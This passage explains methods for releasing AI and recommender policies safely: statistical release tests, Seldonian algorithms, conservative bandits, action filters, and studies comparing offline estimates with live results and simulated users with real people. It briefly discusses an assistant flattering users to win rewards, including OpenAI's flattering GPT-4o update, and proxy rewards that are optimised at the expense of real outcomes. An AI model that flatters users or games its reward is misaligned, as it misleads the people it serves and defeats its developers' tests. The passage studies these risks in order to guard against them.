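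A guarantee is much harder to get for whole replies from a language model. If the largest weight were 20,000, as it could easily be for a 500-token reply, the developer would need about 120 billion sessions under Hoeffding's formula to clear the 0.07 gap. If the developer instead runs the new model in a simulator, every trial has a weight of 1 and about 310 trials are enough under the same formula, but the bound then covers only simulated users.

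### Searching and testing on separate data

Developers usually compare many candidates before they find one worth releasing. If they run independent tests on 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) avoids this by splitting the log. The algorithm uses one-fifth of the data to find a single candidate that seems likely to perform well and pass a test on the other four-fifths. It then runs that test once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

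In the 2015 experiments, the researchers computed the bound in three ways: with the capped formula, with a t-test (a form of the normal approximation) and with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the log to see how much the estimate varies. The capped formula needed the most data, while with the bootstrap they found improvements from as few as 50 runs. The share of policies wrongly declared safe stayed below 0.6% with every method, against a permitted 5%. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also notes that exact bounds can require too much data to be practical in fields such as robotics, but that bootstrap bounds are only approximate.

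The 5% applies to each release. If a company tests a slightly worse version every week and the tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of approving at least one of those versions in a year. It could divide the 5% across the 52 tests, but each test would then need about 9,900 sessions instead of 2,800, by the normal approximation.

Even when a test has a 5% error rate, far more than 5% of the versions it approves can be worse than the baseline. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are slightly worse than the baseline and 10 are better, and that the test approves 5% of the worse ones and half of the better ones. It will approve about 4.5 worse versions and 5 better ones, so nearly half of the releases will make the system worse. The test protects users better when developers already have good reason to expect the candidates to be improvements.

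### Limits on harms other than lost reward

A policy can raise the average reward while making something else worse. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the split-data method to any harm that a user of the algorithm can measure. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

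Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

There can be several such conditions, each with its own error rate. The algorithm uses one part of the data to select a candidate that has a high reward and is likely to pass the *safety test*. This test then uses the other part to check every condition, and the algorithm returns the candidate if it passes and "No Solution Found" otherwise. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the researchers' plain-language account, explains that the second answer is necessary because users may ask for something impossible, such as two incompatible kinds of fairness, or for more certainty than their data can support.

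The group used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to test the method on a calculator that decides how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so the condition was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial policy. A standard learning algorithm often made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

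By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. The patients were also simulated, and Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use. The experiment does show how a penalty differs from a condition. A learning algorithm may return a policy that incurs the penalty if the estimated reward is large enough, or if too little data makes the estimated harm too low. The safety test rejects a policy unless the evidence shows that the condition holds.

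A second experiment used real records from 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their university grades from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept this difference within 0.05 points, with approximately 95% probability, and never returned "No Solution Found". When the task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, only the Seldonian versions, of the methods tested, reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness.

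The 2019 paper states that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered, so the user still has to know what to forbid. If an assistant is rewarded for the number of hearts it receives and nobody has written a condition against flattery, a flattering version can pass every test.

### Several guardrails at once

Companies often express such conditions as *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse by more than a set margin, whatever the main metric does. When a single version is chosen in advance, adding guardrails does not make a harmful version more likely to pass, because it must still pass the test for the harm it causes. However, adding guardrails makes good versions fail more often. A version with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has an 11% chance of passing them all.

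The problem is worse when developers search through thousands of candidates. If they split the log, a candidate that looks safe in one half may fail in the other by chance. If they test every candidate on the whole log, making each test stricter to compensate (a *Bonferroni correction*) may leave almost no candidates that pass.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for candidates and tests them on the same data. The algorithm computes a lower bound for each candidate on every guardrail and takes the worst one. It adds random noise to this bound and to the pass mark, then shortlists candidates that pass. The noise prevents any single session from having much influence on the shortlist, which limits how far the search can select candidates that look good only by chance. The algorithm can then test the shortlist on the full log with only a slightly stricter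 error rate. It returns the candidate with the best main metric among those that pass every guardrail, or the baseline if none does.

SNPL was tested on a technology company's experiment with text-message notifications, using 2,949 candidate policies. The policies had to retain at least as many users as the baseline without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99.3% of simulations, while the best alternative did so in 34%. SNPL approved no policy that broke a guardrail. These results use its strict bounds, which hold for any sample size.

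Approximate bounds were less reliable in small samples. In tests with 500 or fewer observations, up to 44% of the policies approved by one data-splitting method broke a guardrail, when the permitted rate was 10%. SNPL made no such errors with approximate bounds, but its advantage depends on the problem. On synthetic data with clearer differences between policies, it found a new policy in only 20% of runs with 2,500 candidates, while the Bonferroni correction found one in 54%. Cho and colleagues recommend SNPL for problems with many candidates and weak signals, which they designed it to handle.

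Part of a new policy can also pass a test. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) find a group of policies that perform almost equally well on the training data. Where these policies choose different actions, the evidence is weak, so the new policy abstains and the baseline is used instead. For the assistant, the log might show clearly that a clarifying question helps with hard requests but leave the effect on easy ones uncertain. The new version would then change only how the assistant handles hard requests.

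The algorithm creates several candidate policies, from bold to cautious, by varying a small bonus for abstaining. It tests them on separate data, with a correction for the number of tests, and returns the first that passes. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, it approved a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, and the policies it approved gained more. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

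### A budget for exploration

A release test asks for evidence before users see a new policy. Some systems also need to try actions for which no evidence exists yet. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) limits the cost of doing so. A *bandit* problem is a series of choices in which the system sees only the reward of the action it took. A conservative bandit must satisfy this rule at every moment t:

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total reward the baseline would have earned

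The difference between the two sides is the exploration budget. Suppose the assistant's baseline succeeds in 81% of sessions and the company sets α at 5%. Each baseline session adds 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405 to the budget. A session with an untested action C might fail, so it could use up 0.95 × 0.81 = 0.7695. The company therefore needs 19 baseline sessions for each exploratory session, and 1,000 baseline sessions allow 52 exploratory ones.

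The system can explore more as it learns. A typical algorithm picks the action that might plausibly be best, then checks whether it would stay within the budget if that action earned only its lower confidence bound. If not, it uses the baseline. Once the lower bound for C reaches 0.75, each further session with C reduces the budget by at most 0.0195, so the same budget allows about 2,000 sessions. Once the bound exceeds 0.7695, trying C no longer uses any of the budget.

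This calculation assumes a constant baseline reward that the company already knows, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the reward depends on the situation, and a manager chooses α according to how much risk the company will accept. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) handles a baseline whose value is unknown. Old logs improve its estimates but don't add to the exploration budget, so a company can't use last year's good results to justify losses in this year's experiments. A company can set a separate reserve to allow some early losses, but the reserve adds no statistical confidence.

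The 2026 rule also applies to expected rewards, and actual rewards can be lower. The assistant's baseline is expected to succeed in about 81 of 100 sessions, but about one time in eight it would succeed in 76 or fewer, which is below 95% of the expected number. A company that needs a limit on actual losses has to allow for this random variation.

A budget that accumulates also allows bursts of losses. After a million baseline sessions, the assistant could fail in more than 52,000 consecutive sessions without breaking the rule, and all the failures could fall on the same group of users. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit in every round, so each action must be expected to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. This prevents bursts, but the system can never try an action it knows nothing about, so it has to learn about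 new actions from similar ones.

In long interactions, returning to the baseline policy may not stop the losses. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the baseline may not immediately rebuild the budget, because its next reward depends on the state that earlier actions left behind. For example, if a coding agent has broken a project, the old version has to start from the broken project. The paper also warns that a policy with a good long-run average may perform poorly for a long time before reaching it.

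### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, combine the release test with continual learning. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) was designed for tasks such as ranking search results. It works as follows:

1. The system starts with the baseline in use and makes a copy of it to train.
2. The policy in use responds to each query, and the system records the action, its probability and the reward.
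3. The system updates the copy from the new record, using importance weighting.
4. It computes a lower bound on the copy's value and an upper bound on the value of the policy in use.
5. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the copy goes into use. Its choices then produce data about actions that the old policy rarely took.

SEA explores only by releasing policies that have passed the test, so it doesn't need a separate budget of bad sessions. Its test is stricter than a comparison with a fixed 0.81 because it also accounts for uncertainty about the current policy. With empirical Bernstein bounds, the assistant's new version would need about 12,600 sessions to pass instead of 9,400.

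With δ = 0.05, each bound may fail with a probability of up to 5%, so Jagerman and colleagues guarantee at least 90% at any one time. This is weaker than a 90% guarantee for the whole run, since SEA tests again after every query. The 90% is also best treated as approximate, because SEA trains and tests the copy on the same records, which the Seldonian method avoids with its separate safety test.

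In experiments with simulated clicks, SEA never deployed a worse policy. The most difficult test used the Istella-s collection, where almost 90% of documents were irrelevant, and simulated users who clicked nearly at random. A standard online learner did worse than the baseline ranking throughout 10 million queries, while SEA kept the baseline. But SEA also kept the baseline on two other collections with near-random clicks, where the online learner eventually found better rankings. On one of them, the online learner finished with a ranking-quality score of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for SEA.

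Jagerman and colleagues also tried a version that compares the two estimates without confidence bounds. It was just as safe in their experiments and usually released improvements sooner. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how much protection the bounds add. The bounds would mainly help in rarer or noisier cases than those tested, and a developer has to decide whether that is worth the slower learning.

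### Cost limits and action filters

A *constrained Markov decision process* treats harm as a separate quantity. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version also gives each action a cost c, and the developer looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

Suppose users abandon 2% of sessions when the assistant answers at once and 8% when it asks a question first, and the company will accept an abandonment rate of at most 5%. If the assistant asks first in a share q of sessions, its success rate is 0.8 + 0.1q and its abandonment rate is 0.02 + 0.06q. The best policy within the limit is to ask first in half of sessions, which gives a success rate of 85%, while the best policy without the limit is to always ask first.

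In larger problems, training usually maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. In the example, λ settles at 0.1/0.06, or about 1.67, where the two actions score equally. The limit applies to the finished policy, so the algorithm may exceed it many times while λ is adjusting. This is acceptable in a simulator, but training on live users requires another safeguard.

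The method also needs a risk signal, and Jagerman and colleagues note that a good one is hard, and sometimes impossible, to design for search. This is one reason they compare policies with a baseline instead. Abandoned sessions are easy to count, but it is harder to measure the harm from a misleading answer that pleased the user.

An *action filter* blocks actions that the developer knows to be unsafe. A coding agent's filter might block any command that deletes files outside the current project. Filters work from the first session and need no data about failures, so they suit actions that should never be tried, even during exploration. They cannot block dangers the developer did not foresee, and a series of permitted commands may still do damage. For free text, the filter is usually another model, which will miss some harmful replies.

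Filters also affect later off-policy evaluation. If a filter blocks an action that the system would have chosen 20% of the time and the system draws again, the probabilities of the remaining actions rise by a factor of 1/0.8. If the log records the unfiltered probabilities, every importance weight will be 25% too large. The log will also contain no outcomes for blocked actions, so engineers can't use it to check whether the filter is too strict.

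### Gaps in the guarantees

**Rare disasters.** An average-cost limit treats a policy that incurs a cost of 0.001 in every session the same as one that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one session out of a million. A *tail-risk constraint* separates them by limiting the average cost of the worst sessions, such as the worst 0.01%, a measure called conditional value at risk. In that 0.01%, the average cost is 0.001 for the first policy and 10 for the second. This constraint needs a lot of data, since a log of 1,000 sessions will usually contain none of the worst 0.01%. For the worst harms, action filters and simulations that deliberately provoke failures are more practical.

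Averages can also hide losses for a minority of users. A developer can add a guardrail for each group, but if a group makes up 5% of sessions, the log must be 20 times as large to measure that group's average as precisely as the average over all users.

**A harmful baseline.** SEA assumes that the baseline's actions are always safe to take, which its designers consider very reasonable in practice. The assumption is less reasonable for a chat assistant than for a search engine, where the worst result is a poor ranking. While OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was in use, it was the baseline, and a test against it would have accepted a successor that flattered users just as much. Small permitted losses can also accumulate. If each of ten releases may be 5% worse than the one before, the last may have only about 60% of the original value.

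An absolute limit avoids both problems. The developer could require, for example, that the upper bound on the rate of harmful medical advice stay below 0.1%, whatever the current version does. In the Seldonian framework, g would then be the harm rate minus 0.001. But the current version may also fail this condition, so the developer can't always respond to "No Solution Found" by keeping it. The developer needs a safer fallback, such as withdrawing the feature or passing medical questions to a person.

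All these bounds assume that future users will resemble those in the log. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption is false, and that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change. More data from the same period would narrow the interval but would not make it more relevant to the next period.

Sawarni and colleagues offer some protection against small changes in how well each action works, but not against changes in the kinds of requests that users bring. Suppose that the average rewards of two actions may shift by a combined total of s. A policy that always takes one action could lose s, but one that chooses between them with equal probability could lose only s/2. Their bonus for abstaining has the same effect as planning for this worst case.

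Developers can test for those changes without user feedback by comparing new requests with the log. To detect that the same action now works less well, they need to know outcomes. If the assistant's success rate fell from 88% to 81%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 150 sessions with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If only one session in a thousand produced such an outcome, this would take about 150,000 sessions. Drift tests therefore limit how long a failed guarantee goes unnoticed, but they cannot protect the users whose sessions provide the evidence.

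## How well offline estimates predict live results

The guarantees in the previous section depend on assumptions about the log, the weights and future users. Several companies have checked offline estimates more directly, by comparing them with live experiments on the same versions. Such a comparison can answer three separate questions: whether the predicted value is right, whether the estimates rank the candidates correctly, and whether they lead to the right decision about which to test live. An estimator that always returned half the true value would rank every candidate perfectly, but hardly any would appear to beat the baseline, so the company would test almost none of them.

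### Adyen's payment tests

Adyen processes payments for other businesses. When a customer pays, a recommender system can adjust the request sent to the customer's bank to make the bank more likely to authorise it. In *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, Egg (2025) reports that 58% of the company's A/B tests of such systems were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing time a year. Egg therefore tried to identify weak versions from logged data before running A/B tests.

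The existing system usually took the action with the highest predicted success and occasionally explored at random. Only the exploration traffic had usable logging probabilities, so the weighting estimators relied on it. This made the weights large, because a version that nearly always picks one action differs greatly from one that chooses at random. Egg clipped the weights and found that most of the variance disappeared after about a million transactions.

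For each A/B test completed over a year, Egg computed the live metric and four offline estimates, then measured how well each estimate correlated with the live metric each week. The correlation was above 0.8 every week for IPS and self-normalised IPS. It was negative for the direct method and stayed near zero for the doubly robust estimator. Egg suspects that a poor reward model is the cause but leaves this to further work.

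A reward model can rank versions of a system in the wrong order for the same reason the kidney-stone totals made the worse treatment look better. Suppose the system mostly used one adjustment on payments that banks tend to refuse. A model that does not fully account for this will predict the worst results for the versions that use the adjustment most, even if they are the best.

The doubly robust estimator should survive a bad reward model if the logging probabilities are correct, and the success of IPS suggests that they were. Clipping could explain why it didn't. The weights correct the model's errors, so clipping them leaves part of each error in place. In this invented example, clipping removes half of the weight from every action:

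| Version | True success rate | Direct method | Clipped IPS | Clipped, self-normalised IPS | Clipped doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The doubly robust estimate is now halfway between the true rate and the backwards prediction, so it can't be used to tell the versions apart. Clipped IPS ranks the versions correctly, although every value is wrong. The example reproduces Adyen's pattern, but Egg does not say whether clipping affected the doubly robust estimates.

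Adyen's result is good evidence that offline estimates can rank versions correctly, but weaker evidence that they predict the values of live results. Egg lists the average size of the error as a second measure but does not report it or the number of A/B tests. The correlations also use the live metric itself instead of the gain over the baseline. If some tests covered payments that banks nearly always authorise and others covered riskier ones, an estimator that always predicted no change would still correlate well with the live results. Egg projects that finding better versions sooner would yield 9 to 54 million extra transactions in six months.

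### Spotify, Amazon and Criteo

*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) compared 12 ways of recommending playlists on Spotify. Each ran live on about 1% of users in the summer of 2018. The live metric was the share of displayed playlists from which the user streamed a track for at least 30 seconds.

The best offline estimator was self-normalised IPS with weights clipped at 100,000. It ordered 54 of the 66 pairs of methods correctly, and its top two methods were also the top two in live use. But its values were far too high. The best live method had 1.56 times the baseline's streaming rate, while the offline estimate was 2.59 times.

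Without normalisation, and with weights clipped at 100, the estimator put only 44 pairs in the right order and ranked the fourth-worst method first. Nearly all the differences it estimated between methods were still statistically significant. Using a log of fully random recommendations avoided the bias, but the log contained only 6,285 sessions, and the resulting estimates put 46 pairs in the right order. Gruson and colleagues compared these settings on the same 12 live results, so the best setting may do less well on new methods.

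*How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied 114 pairs of ranking models for product search at Amazon. The researchers used *interleaving* to measure units purchased in live search. This method merges the results of both models into one list for each shopper and needs far less traffic than an A/B test. Offline, they scored the models on about two million past queries with 36 metrics, most of which give higher scores to models that rank purchased products near the top.

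The best metrics ranked the better model higher in 107 of the 114 pairs, or 94%. The paper's figure of 97% covers only the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. In the other 13 pairs, they were right 9 times. Metrics based on estimated purchase probabilities, instead of actual purchases, agreed with the live results only 62% to 78% of the time. Yet they showed significant offline differences in slightly more pairs than the best metrics did, so showing such differences is no evidence that a metric ranks models correctly.

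Criteo's advertisements are harder to evaluate because each can show several products, and the number of possible lists is enormous. In one set of Criteo logs, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, found that the average inverse of the logging probability rose from 12 for advertisements with one product to 3.5 billion for those with six. Gilotte and colleagues therefore clipped the weights at 100 when they compared offline and live gains in clicks across 39 A/B tests:

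| Estimator | Correlation with live gain | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped IPS | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Self-normalised over the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Self-normalised within groups | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Normalised for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipped IPS always underestimated the new version. Normalising over the whole log reduces this bias but can still make an improvement look like a loss. In an example from the paper, registered customers are 10% of users and their average reward rises from 10 to 12, while everyone else's stays at 1. The true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, normalising over the whole log gives an estimate of 1.8, below the baseline of 1.9. Normalising each group separately gives the correct 2.1.

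The share of pairs in the right order puts the four studies on roughly the same scale. A correlation of ρ corresponds to a share of 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π if both sets of results follow a bell curve, which is an assumption for Adyen and Criteo:

| Study | Live comparisons | Best offline method | Live metric | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg (Adyen) | A year of A/B tests | IPS, plain or self-normalised | Payment success | About 80% |
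| Gruson and colleagues (Spotify) | 12 methods | Clipped, self-normalised IPS | Streams per playlist shown | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues (Amazon) | 114 pairs | Ranking score from past purchases | Units purchased | 94% |
| Gilotte and colleagues (Criteo) | 39 A/B tests | Clipped IPS, normalised for each situation | Clicks | About 66% |

Amazon's figure is higher partly because most of its pairs differed clearly. Offline estimates are least reliable for small differences, which also take the longest to settle in live experiments.

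### Choosing an offline metric

Many teams use simpler ranking scores instead of weighted estimates. *Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) adds up the value of the items in a list, giving less weight to lower positions. The normalised version, nDCG, divides each user's total by the highest total possible for that user, so a perfect list scores 1. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) proves that this division can reverse the order of the systems being compared.

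In a small example adapted from theirs, two users each see one item. Model A gives both users an item worth 1. Model B gives the first user an item worth 0 and the second an item worth 2.5, the best available for that user. B has the higher average value, 1.25 against 1. Normalising by the best value available to each user gives A scores of 1 and 0.4 and B scores of 0 and 1, so A now has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.5. The ranking reverses because normalising gives both users equal influence, even though the second has more to gain.

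Jeunen and colleagues then examined a week of a live experiment on a short-video feed with over 40 million users. Across days, DCG's correlation with the live reward was as high as 0.98, while nDCG's was as low as −0.93. Both metrics predicted the right direction for all 20 live improvements tested, but a metric that always predicted improvement would have done as well. The 20 cases also came from five days and four measures of a single experiment. Normalisation is not always a problem, since some of Amazon's best metrics were versions of nDCG.

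A rise in an offline metric can also predict a gain in one business outcome and a loss in another. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained a single recommender for the online shop OTTO that could shift its emphasis between clicks and orders. They gave five random groups of users different settings for two weeks and recorded about 26.5 million impressions. Their offline metric Recall@20 measures how often the item a user clicked next was among the model's top 20. A 1% rise in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% rise in the click rate but a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Multiplying Recall@20 by the share of those top-20 clicks that ended in an order gave a metric that predicted units sold.

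The study has millions of impressions but only five values of each offline metric, all from one model. The relationship may not hold for a model of a different design, or for much larger gains. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They found that better offline scores went with better performance, but with diminishing returns.

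### Predicting engagement with a chat assistant

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested offline predictions for a conversational assistant at Meta. Each candidate model answers the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and a classifier scores each reply for the chance that the user would return within six hours. A formula then predicts engagement over seven days of live use from the average score and three other facts known before launch, including whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the current model.

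The researchers fixed the formula and computed each prediction before its experiment began. In the final batch of 113 comparisons from eight experiments, 68 showed a significant live effect. The formula predicted a direction in 75 comparisons. It was right in 58 and the live result was inconclusive in the other 17, so it never predicted the opposite of a significant effect. Using the classifier's score alone gave 72 predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction.

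Most of the improvement came from comparisons between capability tiers, where the score alone got the direction wrong in 31 of 32 predictions. When both models were in the same tier, the full formula was right in 25 of 42 predictions and the score alone in 23 of 40. The same-tier result is the better guide to the formula's practical value, because Meta uses the formula to choose between training checkpoints and system prompts, which usually means comparing models within a tier. Li and colleagues chose how to analyse the data, including the split by tier, after the live results were known.

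### Fast rewards and delayed outcomes

When the outcome a company cares about arrives weeks after the action, a learning system usually trains on a *proxy reward*, an earlier signal that should predict the outcome. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* describes such a system at the online marketplace Thumbtack, which tested about five push notifications. The system learned from a same-day signal, but the company wanted more conversions within 30 days.

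Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert. But the messages that produced the most same-day signals had the worst conversion rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The following invented figures show how both can be true:

| Message | Users | Tapped the same day | Bookings from those who tapped | Bookings from others | Total bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
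| Y | 1,000 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Whichever message people receive, those who tap are far more likely to book. A system that maximises taps will still choose X and halve the number of bookings. An accurate off-policy estimate of taps would lead to the same mistake, because the problem is the choice of reward. Comparing average taps and average bookings for each message can reveal this problem, but the correlation between taps and bookings across individual users cannot.

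The Thumbtack evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. With only five messages, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance about one time in 15. Counting the proxy over a longer period reversed the sign of the correlation. In a later live test, the one-day signal would again have favoured messages that did poorly at 25 days, but the new reward produced no overall business gain. The researchers attribute the lack of gain to the messages being too similar. They did not randomly assign the old and new rewards, so the test cannot show that changing the reward helped.

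The delay also limits how soon a company can discover that a proxy is misleading. Adding users makes a 30-day result more precise, but the result still takes 30 days. Relying on a misleading proxy can therefore lower the real outcome for weeks while every daily report shows an improvement.

### Rejected versions stay untested

Spotify could try about 200 ideas a week offline but run only five A/B tests. A company that runs live tests only on the versions its offline estimate favours will learn how many of those were real improvements, but not how many improvements it rejected, because it never tested the rejected versions live.

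Suppose 20 of 100 candidate versions are real improvements. If the offline screen misses 16% of improvements, Criteo's lowest rate, it would reject about 3 of them. At 64%, the rate for clipped IPS, it would reject about 13. A company can calculate these rates only if it runs live tests of some versions that fail the screen. Even Criteo's 39 tests include only versions it chose to run, so an earlier screen could have removed other improvements before the comparison.

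This selection also distorts the measured agreement between offline and live results. If the two correlate at 0.8 across all candidates and only the better half by offline score goes live, the correlation among the tested versions falls to about 0.63. A useful screen can therefore look worse than it is, while the good candidates it wrongly rejects go unnoticed because they are never tested live.

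A company can estimate how many improvements it wrongly rejects offline by putting a random sample of rejected versions into live tests. If none of 30 was an improvement, then by the rule of three, up to 10% of the rejected versions could still be improvements, or about 20 of the 195 that Spotify could not test each week. OTTO's experiment avoided part of the problem by running settings from across the range, including those with the lowest offline scores. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) describes a way to run such tests with less data, by using the similarities between two policies to compare them more precisely.

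Egg considers a wrong rejection worse than a wrong pass, as do Gilotte and colleagues. A live test will catch a weak version that passes, but a rejected improvement may be lost for good. This ranking is reasonable when a wrong pass loses only a few clicks or payments, but not when it could cause serious harm, because the live test would then reveal the mistake only by harming users. A random audit of rejected versions should therefore exclude any that failed a safety check.

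### Good agreement on clicks does not cover harm

The live metrics in these studies are clicks, streams, purchases, payments, conversions and engagement, none of which directly measures harm to users. Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare, and that their six-hour signal cannot show whether a user returned because the assistant helped or because it didn't.

Harm is also harder to estimate because it is rarer. With a million equally weighted records, the standard error is 0.05% of the rate for an outcome that occurs 80% of the time, but 10% of the rate for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 records. If two versions of a system were each estimated this way, the difference between their harm rates would have a standard error of about 14% of the rate, so a version that caused 20% more harm could easily go undetected.

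*Impression Share Prediction* (2026) points out that standard offline metrics also do not show how a new ranking model will redistribute impressions, and proposes predicting this before the A/B test. Li and colleagues did not report results separately by language, region or user group, so their screen could pass a version that harms a small group or reject one that helps it.

To validate an offline estimate of harm, a company would have to predict a specific harm before release and then measure that harm in live use. OpenAI has begun to do this with its forecasts of unwanted model behaviour.

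## Experiments that compare simulated users with real people

A simulated user is a language model that writes each message after reading the agent's last one, so it can react to anything a new version of the agent writes. Logs contain only reactions to the old version's replies. The simulated reactions are useful evidence only if real people would react in much the same way. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people and language models the same tasks and the same agent.

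### One customer-service task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 165 tasks for customer-service agents, 115 set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one shop task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

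The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change the shop's database. Davis's order lists a blue steel bottle at $54.04. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis must choose between a return and an exchange. The agent must find the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures and get her confirmation. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation with a stop signal.

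A program then gives a reward of 1 if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and the agent's messages contain both amounts. Otherwise, the reward is 0. An agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still get a reward of 1.

With simulated users, a developer can run the same task many times with different wording, which a company can't ask of a real customer. In one benchmark's original results, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of shop conversations but passed all eight attempts on only about 25% of tasks.

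### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people in all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read a customer's instructions and played the part in a chat window. They collected three human attempts at each task, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

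Their *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare habits, such as the length of messages or how often the user asks for an explanation. If a simulator shows a habit at rate M and people show it at rate H, the score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

so equal rates score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth score compares answers to a questionnaire about the agent. The sixth groups the tasks by difficulty and measures the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people.

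| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| How information is given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

The figures for people show how closely separate groups of participants matched each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to the human rates as two human groups' rates were to each other. The score for matching human success rates makes up only a sixth of the index, so a developer who wants to predict success rates should look at that score separately.

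The simulators were generally too cooperative. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, didn't know which order the purifier was in, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, a person responded to the agent's mistake by repeating "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised when the agent pointed out that a booking was for a different trip, then asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

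GPT-4o changed its request or suggested another approach in 19.1% of messages, and people did so in 8.4%. Simulators also used less accusatory language than people. The researchers did not first identify the agent's errors, so these rates cover every message. The evidence that simulators push back less after a particular error therefore comes mainly from selected examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored almost as well as people on this part of the index.

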